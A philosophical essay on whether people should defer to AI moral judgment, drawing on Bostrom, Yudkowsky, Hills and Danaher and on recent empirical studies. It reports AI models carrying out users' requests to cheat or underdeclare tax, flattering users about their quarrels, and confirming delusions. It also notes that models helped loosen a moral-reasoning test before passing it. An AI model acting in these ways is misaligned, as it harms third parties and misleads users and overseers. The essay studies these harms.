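People might also give up moral authority willingly, if a machine became a better judge of right and wrong than they are. The argument for doing so has three steps:

1. A superintelligence could judge moral questions more reliably than people can.
2. People should follow whoever judges a question more reliably than they do.
3. So people should follow a superintelligence's moral judgments.

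Bostrom argued in a 2003 essay that if people can answer moral questions by reasoning and weighing evidence, a superintelligence could answer them more accurately. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) adds a principle of "epistemic deference", under which we should adopt a superintelligence's opinions wherever we can, because they are more likely than ours to be true. He applies this mainly to the people who will choose the machine's goals. Past generations held moral beliefs that now look appalling, and some of ours are probably also badly wrong, so programmers who wrote today's beliefs into the machine might make our mistakes permanent.

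The programmers could instead tell the machine to do whatever is morally right and let it work out what that is. Bostrom points out that this would fail if there were no moral truth. Even if it succeeded, the result might be terrible for us. For example, if it were right to create as much pleasure as possible, the machine might use the matter in our bodies to build something that felt more pleasure than we do.

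### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a goal for a superintelligence that does not depend on moral truth. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. His "volition" is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. A superintelligence would make the same kind of correction for all of humanity by predicting what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together. It would act on those wishes where they agreed, and leave options open where it could not predict them.

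The correction can go well beyond factual errors. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but says he is protecting other people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

Yudkowsky uses the word "distance" for how hard it would be to explain such a wish to the person who supposedly has it. Box B is a short distance from what Fred asked for, but at a long distance Fred would find his own wish incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks that one person helping another should stay at a short distance, and that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". His reasons are that people predict one another badly and are too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. A machine may have neither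 fault, so he is willing to let it act at a longer distance.

Yudkowsky also thinks his proposal keeps humanity in charge, because the machine's aims would come from human minds. People would still have some effect on the future, but they would not need to exercise their moral agency at all, since the machine could predict the conclusion of a debate that nobody had held. They would also struggle to check the prediction. Fred can check by opening box B, but no one can look up what humanity would think after another thousand years of argument. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and either allow it or stop it. He worries that this would let people from the past veto the future. For example, an American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 might have vetoed it because of interracial marriage.

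### Moral competence and fluent imitation

Step 1 is a prediction about machines that do not exist yet, but researchers have started to measure how well existing AI models reason about morality. These researchers distinguish "moral performance", which means giving acceptable answers, from "moral competence", which means basing those answers on the morally relevant features of the case. A student who memorises model answers can do well in an ethics exam without being competent. Language models are especially capable of this because they have learned from a vast amount of human moral argument.

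In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) found that AI models generally reasoned better than non-experts about short moral stories, the ordinary kind of test question. They warn that such stories make the task too easy, because the writer has already picked out the facts that matter.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that an earlier test understated how well language models reason about moral dilemmas. Philosophers had written checklists of what a good answer to each dilemma should contain, and strong models' answers satisfied only about 60 to 75% of the items. Zhu and Lazar asked three leading models to write checklists for 100 dilemmas, and these covered 84 to 89% of the philosophers' items. They also concluded that 44% of the philosophers' items broke the test's own rules, mostly by being too specific. After they rewrote those items,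 the average score of 13 models rose from 71% to 89%.

The models can identify relevant considerations, but it is less clear that they can weigh them. Before the models passed the test, one AI model proposed more lenient wording for it and another reviewed the change. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, then scored 89%, close to the best model's 92%, so the revised test may mostly measure something easy.

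Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested more directly how models weigh moral values. They described pairs of wrongs, such as an act of physical harm and an act of disloyalty, and asked five models which was worse. Someone who ranks wrongs by seriousness can't think that A is worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. No model's answers fitted a ranking in all 12 versions of the test. Swapping which option came first changed the pattern of answers in 26 of 30 comparisons, though the order of options sways people too. The models had to answer without reasoning step by step, so this is mainly evidence about snap judgments.

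Developers could probably make a model's moral judgments more consistent without making them better. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small model to argue well about dilemmas from classic novels. After training, swapping the options reversed its verdict in 6.6% of hard cases, down from 14.3%, and it hedged much less. But it still sided with whichever party to a dispute was telling the story in 44% of cases, compared with 45% before, and it got slightly worse at identifying the morals of fables.

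Impressive moral language is also poor evidence of better moral judgment. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested 13 models and found that nearly all, whatever their size, wrote in the style that psychologists associate with the most mature moral thinkers. Some models gave reasons that did not match their choices.

A better test is therefore one that a model should fail if it has only learned what good answers sound like. Researchers can hide the relevant fact among irrelevant ones, as Kilov and colleagues' criticism suggests, or write dilemmas in which the noblest-sounding answer is wrong. They can also challenge the model's justification and see whether it holds up, as *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) does.

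However, no such test could easily show that a machine judges better than the best people. Winning games shows that a chess program plays well, but a test of moral judgment relies on people to decide the correct answers. If a superintelligence disagreed with every philosopher about some question, it would be marked wrong whether it had understood the question better than they had or made a serious mistake. A good record on questions where people are confident would be some reason to trust it on the others, as it is with a human adviser, but nobody could measure its error rate on the hardest questions.

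Other critics doubt that any machine could have good moral judgment. Wood and Rebera (2026) think, in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, that a virtuous person sees what a situation requires in a way that no set of rules can capture, and that machines lack this ability. This is a good objection to a machine that follows a rulebook, but it is less convincing about modern AI, which learns from examples and already does things, such as recognising sarcasm, that nobody has managed to reduce to rules. The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* that AI has no consciousness, empathy or moral intelligence. If she is right about consciousness and empathy, a machine could not be a good person, but it might still judge reliably, which is all that step 1 requires.

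### Why understanding might matter

Suppose that Nora, a hospital doctor, has one free intensive-care bed and two patients who need it. A machine with an excellent record advises her to give it to the older patient. Few people would object if she trusted the machine about which patient was more likely to survive, but many philosophers think there is something wrong with trusting its moral verdict in the same way. They call this "pure" moral deference, which Matheson explains as already knowing all the relevant non-moral facts and taking only the moral judgment on trust.

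McGrath (2011), in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, treats our suspicion of moral deference as a puzzle for anyone who believes in moral facts. If there are moral facts, just as there are geographical ones, it is unclear why we shouldn't learn them from an expert. Davia and Palmira, in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, suggest that we are suspicious because deferring about morality usually means deferring to someone whose judgment is no better than ours. If that is the whole explanation, the suspicion should disappear when the adviser is a superintelligence with better moral judgment than ours.

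*Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) distinguishes knowing that an act is right from understanding why. If Nora trusts the machine, she can know that the older patient should get the bed but not understand why. To understand, she would have to be able to follow someone else's explanation, give her own, and reason from the reasons to the conclusion and back, both in this case and in similar ones. These abilities take practice. Hills also thinks that an act has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper's act lacks this worth if he gives the correct change only because someone told him it was right.

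David Enoch, in *Moral Deference*, answers that people have a duty to minimise the risk of acting wrongly, other things being equal. If Nora has good grounds to think that the machine will choose the right patient more often than she will, she risks someone else's life by insisting on her own judgment. A patient who wrongly lost the bed would take little comfort from knowing that she had thought the matter through for herself. Enoch thinks deference in such cases can be admirable and even obligatory.

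Enoch is right about the night when Nora has to choose, and Hills herself accepts that some people should do as a better judge tells them. But Nora will face such decisions for thirty years. Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, points out that acquiring a moral belief on trust is much less troubling than keeping it on trust. He imagines learning from someone else that it is wrong to hunt arctic foxes to extinction, and still having no other reason to believe it twenty years later. This suggests that Nora should defer when the decision is urgent and try to understand the reasons afterwards.

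If a machine's best explanation of its moral judgments were far beyond a person's understanding, she would always have to choose between judgments she understood and the machine's more accurate ones. A machine that could explain anything could probably also make a bad argument sound convincing, so her feeling that she understood would be weak evidence that the machine was right.

### Counting the errors

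Enoch's argument depends on how many mistakes deference prevents, after allowing for any damage to Nora's own judgment. Suppose she gets 20% of hard cases wrong by herself and the machine gets 5% wrong. After years of relying on it she is out of practice, and when it is unavailable she gets 40% wrong. If the machine is missing in a fraction *m* of cases, her overall error rate is

0.05(1 − *m*) + 0.40*m* = 0.05 + 0.35*m*.

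This is below 0.20 as long as *m* is less than 0.15/0.35, or about 43%. If the machine is missing in 10% of cases, for example, she makes 85 mistakes in 1,000 cases instead of 200. These error rates are invented, and finding realistic ones would take experiments on people who use AI advice, but deferring leads to clearly fewer mistakes over a wide range of numbers.

The calculation gives every case equal weight. But the machine might fail mostly in emergencies, such as a war or a cyberattack, when mistakes do more harm. If mistakes in those cases did five times as much harm, deference would stop being worthwhile once the machine was unavailable in 13% of cases.

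It also leaves out everyone except Nora. If a million people face the same question and judge it independently, about 200,000 of them get it wrong, and the others can argue with them. If they all follow one machine, they are all right 95% of the time and all wrong the other 5%. Following the machine leads to fewer mistakes on average, but when it is wrong, hardly anyone is in a position to notice.

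Independent people can also correct one another, as in the jury theorem. If seven people each err 20% of the time, their majority is wrong in only about 3% of cases, which is better than the machine. If relying on the machine has raised their error rates to 40%, the majority is wrong in 29% of cases. Real people share prejudices, as the long acceptance of slavery shows, so their majority would be wrong more often than 3% of the time. Still, the comparison suggests that a loss of skill could damage a society's ability to catch mistakes more than it damages any one person's decisions.

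Consulting several AI systems would help only if they made different mistakes. In one set of cases in *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), human annotators were asked how a moral principle related to each case, and they most often chose "irrelevant". Leading models and freely available ones both most often chose "morally wrong", at almost the same rate (57% and 56%). If one company's model became everyone's adviser, that company would have enormous influence over what people believed was right. The encyclical makes a similar objection to a morality set by a few.

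*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) recommends a more limited kind of deference, in which people add the machine's verdict to their other evidence instead of letting it replace their own reasons. Nora would have to keep thinking, which should slow the loss of her skill. Her opinion would also help her spot the machine's errors. Suppose there are two possible answers and her errors (still 20%) are independent of the machine's. They would then disagree in 23% of cases, and the machine would be wrong in 17% of those, compared with 5% of all cases. Nora should usually still follow the machine when they disagree, but she would have good reason to check its answer first.

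Error rates don't measure the value of understanding. If Hills is right, Nora misses something when she acts on trust in the machine, even in the 95% of cases where it is correct. Few people would let a patient die so that a doctor could understand her own decision, but people might accept many more mistakes when someone is deciding whether to forgive a friend, because most would want forgiveness to come from the forgiver's own judgment.

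### Moral deskilling

In the sum, Nora's error rate doubled because she was out of practice. Vallor calls this "moral deskilling". In a 2015 paper, she compared it to what happened to machinists when automatic tools took over the skilled part of their work. She argues roughly as follows:

1. People acquire moral judgment by making moral decisions, seeing what happens and correcting themselves.
2. Machines that make those decisions for them take away the practice.
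3. So people who rely on such machines will lose their moral judgment or never acquire it.
4. Virtues depend on judgment, so their characters will suffer too.

Step 4 is plausible because good intentions are not enough to act well. For example, a generous person who can't tell when people want help will often annoy them. Step 1 is close to Aristotle's claim that people become just by doing just acts, and it too needs evidence about how quickly moral skill fades.

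The argument is weaker for someone like Nora than for the doctors who come after her. She learned to allocate beds before the machine arrived, and she still makes moral decisions all day when she speaks to frightened families or deals with a careless colleague. A doctor who trained later might never have allocated beds herself. She would have nothing to compare the machine's verdicts with, and once the older doctors had retired, the hospital might have nobody who could tell that the machine was going wrong. Vallor does not think this is inevitable, because technology can also improve moral skills, depending on how people design and use it.

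### Three kinds of moral adviser

Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an "artificial moral advisor" in 2018. Nora would tell it which principles she accepts, for example that she should save as many years of life as possible but never count a disability against a patient. It would gather the facts, apply her principles without tiring or showing favouritism, and recommend a patient. She could ignore the recommendation, so she would keep her authority.

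This adviser has a narrower role than the superintelligence in step 1, because it corrects lapses in how Nora applies her values but largely leaves the values unchanged. If she thought foreigners mattered less, it would help her discriminate against them more consistently, unless its designers had ruled out such values. It would also do little to stop deskilling, since she could just read the recommendation and act on it.

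Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers raised a similar worry about lack of practice when they proposed a "Socratic assistant" in 2020. It would ask Nora what she meant by "the patient who will benefit most", and point out that she had decided a similar case differently last month. It would check her facts and logic and remind her that she was tired, but it would leave the conclusion to her. This would give her the practice that Hills and Vallor think she needs. But she would probably still make more mistakes than a good machine. If questioning reduced her error rate from 20% to 12%, for example, she would make 70 more mistakes in 1,000 cases than a machine that erred 5% of the time. Questioning would also take longer, and a skilful questioner can steer people towards a conclusion without stating it.

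The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold discuss the possibility of giving machines the authority to decide. They argue that a powerful machine would be safe only if it behaved much better than people do, since people easily ignore the suffering of strangers. They see two problems. The "getting started" problem is that people would have to tell the machine what to aim for, but they are confused about their ideals and disagree with one another. The "destination" problem is that if the machine succeeded, people might live in "a well-curated moral zoo" without noticing the fences. In their example, a machine that allocated health care might be fairer and more efficient than doctors, but it would take away some of their discretion. They add that losing the freedom to behave badly can be progress, as when countries abolished slavery.

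A machine could have better values than Nora and still leave the decision to her, so the need for machines with good values does not support Price and Vold's conclusion that safety seems to require giving machines moral authority. The case for authority is strongest where people would reject good advice and others would suffer as a result, as Persson and Savulescu expect of voters on climate change. It is weaker in Nora's hospital, because she wants to choose the right patient and would probably listen.

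A hospital could also combine the two kinds of adviser. Nora could accept a machine's verdict at three in the morning, when two patients are waiting for one bed, and go through the case with a Socratic assistant the next day. New doctors could decide old cases before seeing the machine's recommendations. They would get practice without putting patients at risk, and the hospital would learn how often they disagreed with the machine.

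## How people behave when they delegate to AI or take its advice

Nora's error rates were invented, but researchers have started to measure how real people behave when they hand tasks to AI systems or ask them for advice. Most of these experiments observe people only briefly, so they can detect a change in how people exercise their moral agency but could miss a loss of capacity that takes months or years to appear.

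### Cheating through a machine

People might behave worse when they act through a machine because they don't have to do the bad thing themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), using a common measure of dishonesty. In their first study, 597 people each watched ten die rolls in private and earned one US cent for every spot they reported. Honest people could expect to earn about 35 cents, while anyone who reported ten sixes would earn 60, whatever they had rolled.

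Some people reported the rolls themselves. The others had to delegate the reporting to a machine, and the researchers varied how participants could instruct it. A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and the results were nearly the same as in the first study.

| Who reported | What the person chose | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The person | The number to report after each roll | 95% |
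| A machine following rules | The number to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | One of three sets of past reports (honest, partly honest or all sixes) | about 50% |
| A machine with a goal | A point on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The first study assigned people to methods at random, so the groups should have been equally able to tell right from wrong. The drop from 95% to 15% therefore reflects a change in how much people used that ability. The dial may have exaggerated the drop, because its seven settings offered more ways to cheat a little than the three sets of examples did. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead.

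Köbis and colleagues think people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest, and the dial lets them profit without stating a lie. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why a quarter of people cheated when they had to write the lie out as a rule. The researchers had not expected that result, and participants' answers to questions about their moral feelings showed no clear pattern.

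Someone who turns the dial towards profit knows less about what will happen than someone who writes "if I roll a 1, report a 6". This hardly excuses the first person, who had a fair idea of what "maximize profit" meant and could have chosen accuracy.

### Refusing a dishonest order

People can also instruct an AI model in ordinary language, as they would an employee. Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions for the die-roll task, both for a human agent and for a model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for the human and those for the model. In a similar experiment, people earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their earnings, knowing that a 35% tax would go to the Red Cross. They intended the model to declare 82.9% of their income and the human agent 85.0%, a small but real difference.

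The agents themselves differed much more in how often they obeyed requests to cheat as much as possible, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. In the die-roll task, human agents obeyed 42% of the time and GPT-4 93%. In the tax task, the figures were 26% and 61%. The human agents often refused even though they could have earned a bonus by obeying.

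If 1,000 people gave dishonest orders in the die-roll task, human agents would carry out 420 of them and GPT-4 would carry out 930. Using GPT-4 instead of human agents would therefore more than double the cheating, although nobody had become more dishonest. A clerk who refuses a dishonest order exercises her moral agency and prevents the fraud. If her employer replaces her with an obedient machine, she may be as honest as ever, but she can no longer prevent the fraud by refusing.

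Developers can restore some of this protection. Cheating fell most when the researchers added a sentence to the user's instructions that explicitly banned false reports of the die rolls. General reminders about fairness worked less well, which is a problem because no company can write a separate ban for every kind of fraud. Newer models may refuse more often than the ones tested, which date from 2023 and 2024, but this isn't guaranteed, since GPT-4 was the oldest of the four and the easiest to restrain.

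Participants did not seem eager to give up control. After trying all the options, 74% said they would rather do the task themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. They kept their authority throughout, since the machine did only what they asked. The experiments involved small sums and no colleagues who might notice the cheating, but behaviour in the die-roll task predicts some dishonesty in everyday life, such as travelling without a ticket.

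### Advice that flatters

Bad advice can lead people to make bad decisions even when they decide for themselves. AI models often agree with users or praise them too much, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum's users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average.

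The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it for eight rounds with an AI model that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. Those who were endorsed rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

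The flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may explain the effect. Someone who hears only her own side of a quarrel still makes a moral judgment, but without facts she needs. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. Labelling the advice as AI-generated would probably not help much. People trusted the same words less when they thought an AI had written them, but the words influenced their judgment just as strongly.

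The experiments had no neutral condition, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. So we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more willing to apologise. If criticism caused much of the difference, a franker model could improve people's conduct. Participants reported only what they intended to do, and nobody checked whether they made up with the other person.

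### What people ask Claude to decide

Experiments show how AI can affect people under chosen conditions, but not how often those effects occur. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful patterns in 1.5 million conversations with the AI model Claude from one week of December 2025. They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Because transcripts rarely reveal users' true values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for each kind of distortion.

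| Kind of distortion | When the potential arises | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | The conversation could lead the user to false beliefs, as when the model confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment | The user leaves moral judgments to the model, such as whether she is a good person | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | The user hands over decisions or actions that involve her values, such as what to write to a partner | 1 in 6,000 |

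Severe cases were rare, but out of 100 million conversations with AI a day, about 48,000 would involve someone systematically leaving moral judgments to the AI. Mild cases were far more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind of distortion. The problem was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

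Some users asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write every message to a romantic partner and to say when to send it, and they seem to have sent the messages unchanged. Some later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". According to Anthropic, users generally sought this help and accepted it with little resistance. These users had the capacity to write their own messages and the authority to ignore Claude's, but they gave up exercising their judgment. Other users seemed to give up their authority as well. In about 1 in 3,900 conversations, users treated Claude as a supreme authority, and some called it "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

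In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more approval than average. Approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's value judgments or sent its messages, partly because the researchers used expressions of regret to identify such cases. Users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them stayed satisfied, presumably because they still held those beliefs. Training models to please users in the moment may therefore make these problems worse, as Cheng and colleagues also warn about flattery.

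The rates are rough. Claude classified the conversations, and although more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, the scale had only four levels. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, which has an interest in the results. There was also no comparison group, so nobody knows whether these users would have judged better without Claude. People also ask friends, relatives and horoscopes what to do about their partners. The rated conversations suggest that the problem grew between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed during that time.

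### Advice with and without reasons

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI's reasons affect people's moral judgments. The reasons should make little difference if people merely obey machines. In the study, 165 people in Russia answered 18 dilemmas about matters such as sacrificing one person to save several. One group answered alone. A second group heard six other people, who were secretly working for the researchers, give the same answer. The other two groups heard recordings of a robotic voice presented as an AI. One of these groups heard only its answers, and the other also heard a sentence or two of philosophical justification. On 12 of the dilemmas, the answers participants heard went against what most people consider right.

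The AI that gave reasons influenced people more than the AI that did not, and about as much as the six people did. But the six people mostly changed what participants said aloud. Among participants who faced this human majority, 56% of spoken answers differed from their private written answers, compared with under 3% in both AI groups. People who followed the AI's reasons therefore seem to have believed the answers they gave, at least at the time.

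People who are persuaded by a reason are still exercising moral judgment, so this is less worrying than blind obedience, but it is worrying that they were persuaded so easily. If one sentence about the "principle of double effect" can move people towards answers they would normally reject, Nora could not trust a machine's explanation just because she felt she understood it. Some participants said that the AI had made things clearer and that the decision was still entirely their own. In an earlier experiment that Venerina and colleagues cite, people also underestimated how much ChatGPT's moral advice had influenced them.

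The study was small, with about 41 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a difference between the human majority and the AI that gave reasons. It also had no group in which people gave reasons, so we can't tell whether reasons are especially persuasive when they come from a machine. The researchers suggest that the AI's influence might outlast the experiment, but they did not follow up with participants.

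### Enforcing rules and making them

Many people say they don't want machines to make moral decisions, but they may welcome machines that enforce decisions other people have made. In five studies, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026, *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*) found that people judged AI more favourably than humans in this role, such as checking that a company follows its own ethical rules. People thought the machine had no hidden motives, whereas a human inspector might want to please the boss.

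This suggests that people would like to keep the power to make moral rules while giving up some of the power to apply them. But the two are hard to separate, because an inspector often has to decide whether a rule covers an unusual case, and an official who enforces welfare rules may notice that a family doesn't deserve to lose its payments. A lack of selfish motives also doesn't ensure that an AI will apply rules properly. GPT-4 had nothing to gain from withholding tax money from the Red Cross, but it usually helped people do so when they asked.

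### When AI helps people cooperate or think

Other experiments have found that delegation can make people less selfish. In *Human cooperation when acting through autonomous machines* (2019), de Melo, Marsella and Gratch had participants choose between their own comfort as drivers and the good of the environment. People who programmed a self-driving car in advance cooperated more than people who decided while driving. The researchers concluded that programming made the immediate selfish reward less noticeable. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2022) used a game in which a group risks losing its money unless its members contribute enough to a common fund. Groups whose members delegated to artificial agents cooperated more and succeeded more often.

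These results resemble Persson and Savulescu's "cool hour", in which a person commits to doing right before temptation arrives. Instructing a machine can give people such an hour, but it can also let them cheat without admitting it. The outcome probably depends on what people have to think about when they give the instructions. Someone who must specify how her car will treat other people has to consider them, but she can turn a dial towards profit without considering anyone else.

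AI can also correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked more than 2,000 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to explain their evidence to GPT-4 Turbo, which then argued against that evidence. After three rounds, their belief in the theory had fallen by about 20% on average, and the change lasted at least two months. This supports Harris's view that facts and arguments can correct false beliefs, including those behind some prejudices. The study is evidence about factual judgment, but people who are wrong about the facts will often act wrongly too. The same persuasiveness did harm in some of the Claude conversations, where the model told users that their fears of persecution were correct.

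In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues tested an AI system called the "Habermas Machine". Members of small groups in Britain wrote down their views on a divisive political question. The system drafted a statement that it predicted the group would endorse, then revised it in response to their criticisms. The members preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views moved closer together. The mediators were ordinary participants, so professionals might have done better, and agreement doesn't prove that the group was right. But the members had to state their views and respond to a summary of everyone else's, so the system gave them more opportunity to exercise their judgment.

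### Skills after the machine is gone

The best evidence that people lose skills through relying on AI comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results of a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025). The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI in the three months after.

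That is a fall of about a fifth, and it could mean that some patients later develop cancers that the doctors would once have prevented. But the study only compared two periods. The patients may have differed between them, or something else may have changed at the centres.

A newer trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The six experienced doctors' rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell back to 36.3% without it. That final rate was no better than their starting point after the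 researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

The Norwegian trial is also small, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with a modest loss of skill, but a loss as large as the Polish figure looks unlikely. The two studies measured different things, so this comparison is only approximate. Together, they show that deskilling is possible but far from certain, even when a machine does part of the same task every day.

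Colonoscopy is only an analogy for moral judgment. Finding a polyp mostly means noticing something on a screen, and a laboratory can later confirm what it was. A doctor who stops looking for polyps herself also gets little practice elsewhere, whereas Nora would still make other moral decisions every day. But no laboratory test can show her that her moral judgment has become worse, so she might not notice for years.

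Research on learning suggests that AI's effects depend on how people use it. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites one study in which AI assistance made people less persistent and worse at working independently, and another in which students with an AI tutor learned more than students in an active-learning class. Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, report that AI tends to help learners when it guides their thinking and to harm them when it thinks for them. Lara and Deckers's Socratic assistant would guide its users' thinking, but evidence about schoolwork is again only indirect evidence about morality.

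There is almost no direct evidence of moral deskilling. Žnidarič and colleagues collected 937 papers on how digital technology might harm thinking. Of these, 584 reported data, and only 21 of those were about AI. On moral deskilling, they found mostly conceptual work, including Vallor's, and they cite only one quasi-experimental study, which found a modest effect in a classroom. They were looking for harms, so they had reason to include any stronger evidence they found.

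Testing capacity directly would not be especially difficult. A hospital could randomly assign half of its new doctors to see a machine's recommendation before they allocate a bed, and the other half to decide first and see it afterwards. After a year, both groups would judge unfamiliar cases without the machine, including some in which the most important fact was easy to miss. If the first group did clearly worse, that would be much better evidence of moral deskilling than any study of polyp detection.

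## Moral passivity when machines do the important work

Even if a trial found that people who rely on machines keep their moral judgment, they might have few occasions to use it. Danaher argues as follows:

1. Anything that suppresses people's moral agency threatens some of the foundational values of modern civilisation.
2. Current trends in robotics and AI will probably suppress it.
3. So these trends threaten some of those values.

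By "suppress" Danaher means that people will remain moral agents but exercise their agency less. The machines need not be hostile, or even especially clever. He takes the idea partly from the satirical film *Wall-E*, in which people live on a spaceship and ride about in motorised chairs while robots fly the ship and bring them food and entertainment. He thinks something like this could happen.

He gives three reasons for premise 1. Ancient virtue ethics holds that a good life consists in developing traits such as courage and honesty. Liberal states must not coerce people who can make their own moral decisions, and some theories of government depend on citizens actually making such decisions. Lastly, much moral progress has consisted in recognising the agency of people whom others had treated as lacking it, such as slaves and women.

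These reasons are not equally good. The right not to be coerced depends on having the capacity for moral agency, which Danaher thinks people will keep. Someone who never votes or helps anyone has as much right to be left alone as someone who does both. The abolition of slavery would have been no less of an achievement if everyone it freed had led a quiet life. Premise 1 is most convincing about virtue and self-government, because both require people to use their agency.

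### Work, government and private life

Losing one outlet for moral agency might not matter much. Drivers make a moral decision when they slow down for a cyclist, and they could no longer make it in a car without a steering wheel. But Danaher accepts that people could turn their attention to something else and might even exercise their agency more overall. His argument therefore depends on losses in every major area of life, of which he discusses three.

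The first is paid work, through which people meet one another's needs, support their families and develop virtues. He expects machines to take most jobs because they are efficient and never tire, and he doubts that people could retrain fast enough. A basic income, which the state would pay to everyone, could replace their wages. But he thinks it would make them more like moral patients, since they would receive a benefit instead of earning it. This last point is weak, because a pensioner also lives on money she no longer works for and can still run a food bank.

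People without jobs could devote themselves to the second area, politics and law. But governments already use algorithms to look for tax cheats and benefit fraud. Danaher expects them to rely on machines even more as the world becomes too complex for human regulators, which has already happened with high-frequency trading. He fears that officials will become "rubber stamps" as a result. Suppose Ruth, a welfare official, receives a finding that a family is probably committing fraud, based on a pattern in millions of records that nobody in her office can explain.

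Danaher argues that even if the program gives Ruth better information, she has very little left to decide when she can neither understand nor challenge it. But she could challenge it by phoning the family or asking for their bank statements, because ordinary evidence can often settle whether someone has committed fraud. If her office sends her 500 findings a day and no time to check them, she ends up approving them unchecked. Her managers could change that, although saving on staff may be the reason they bought the program.

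The third area is private life, including friendship, art and looking after one's health. Danaher sees a "sliver of hope" here, but points out that dating services already help choose people's partners, and fitness devices prompt and reward people who would once have needed perseverance. The users who sent Claude's messages to their partners are a more recent example.

The order of the three areas matters. People who lose their jobs can turn to politics, and people shut out of politics can turn to their private lives, so the argument fails if people can still exercise moral agency in private life. Private life is also where people can most easily refuse to use a machine.

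### Whether people would give in

Chan, in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and the Crisis of Moral Passivity*, replies that Danaher makes two undefended assumptions. One is that AI will be friendly. Unfriendly AI would probably compete with people for resources instead of paying them an income, and fighting it would give them plenty to do as moral agents. If they lost, they would be annihilated, so passivity would not be the problem.

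This objection limits the argument but does not refute it, because a warning about one possible future does not have to show that the others are impossible. If AI had a 70% chance of being friendly, and friendly AI had a 50% chance of making most people passive, there would still be a 35% chance of a crisis. Chan also overlooks a possibility between friendly AI and war with AI, in which thousands of separate systems could each follow their owners' instructions and together leave people worse off, with no enemy for anyone to fight.

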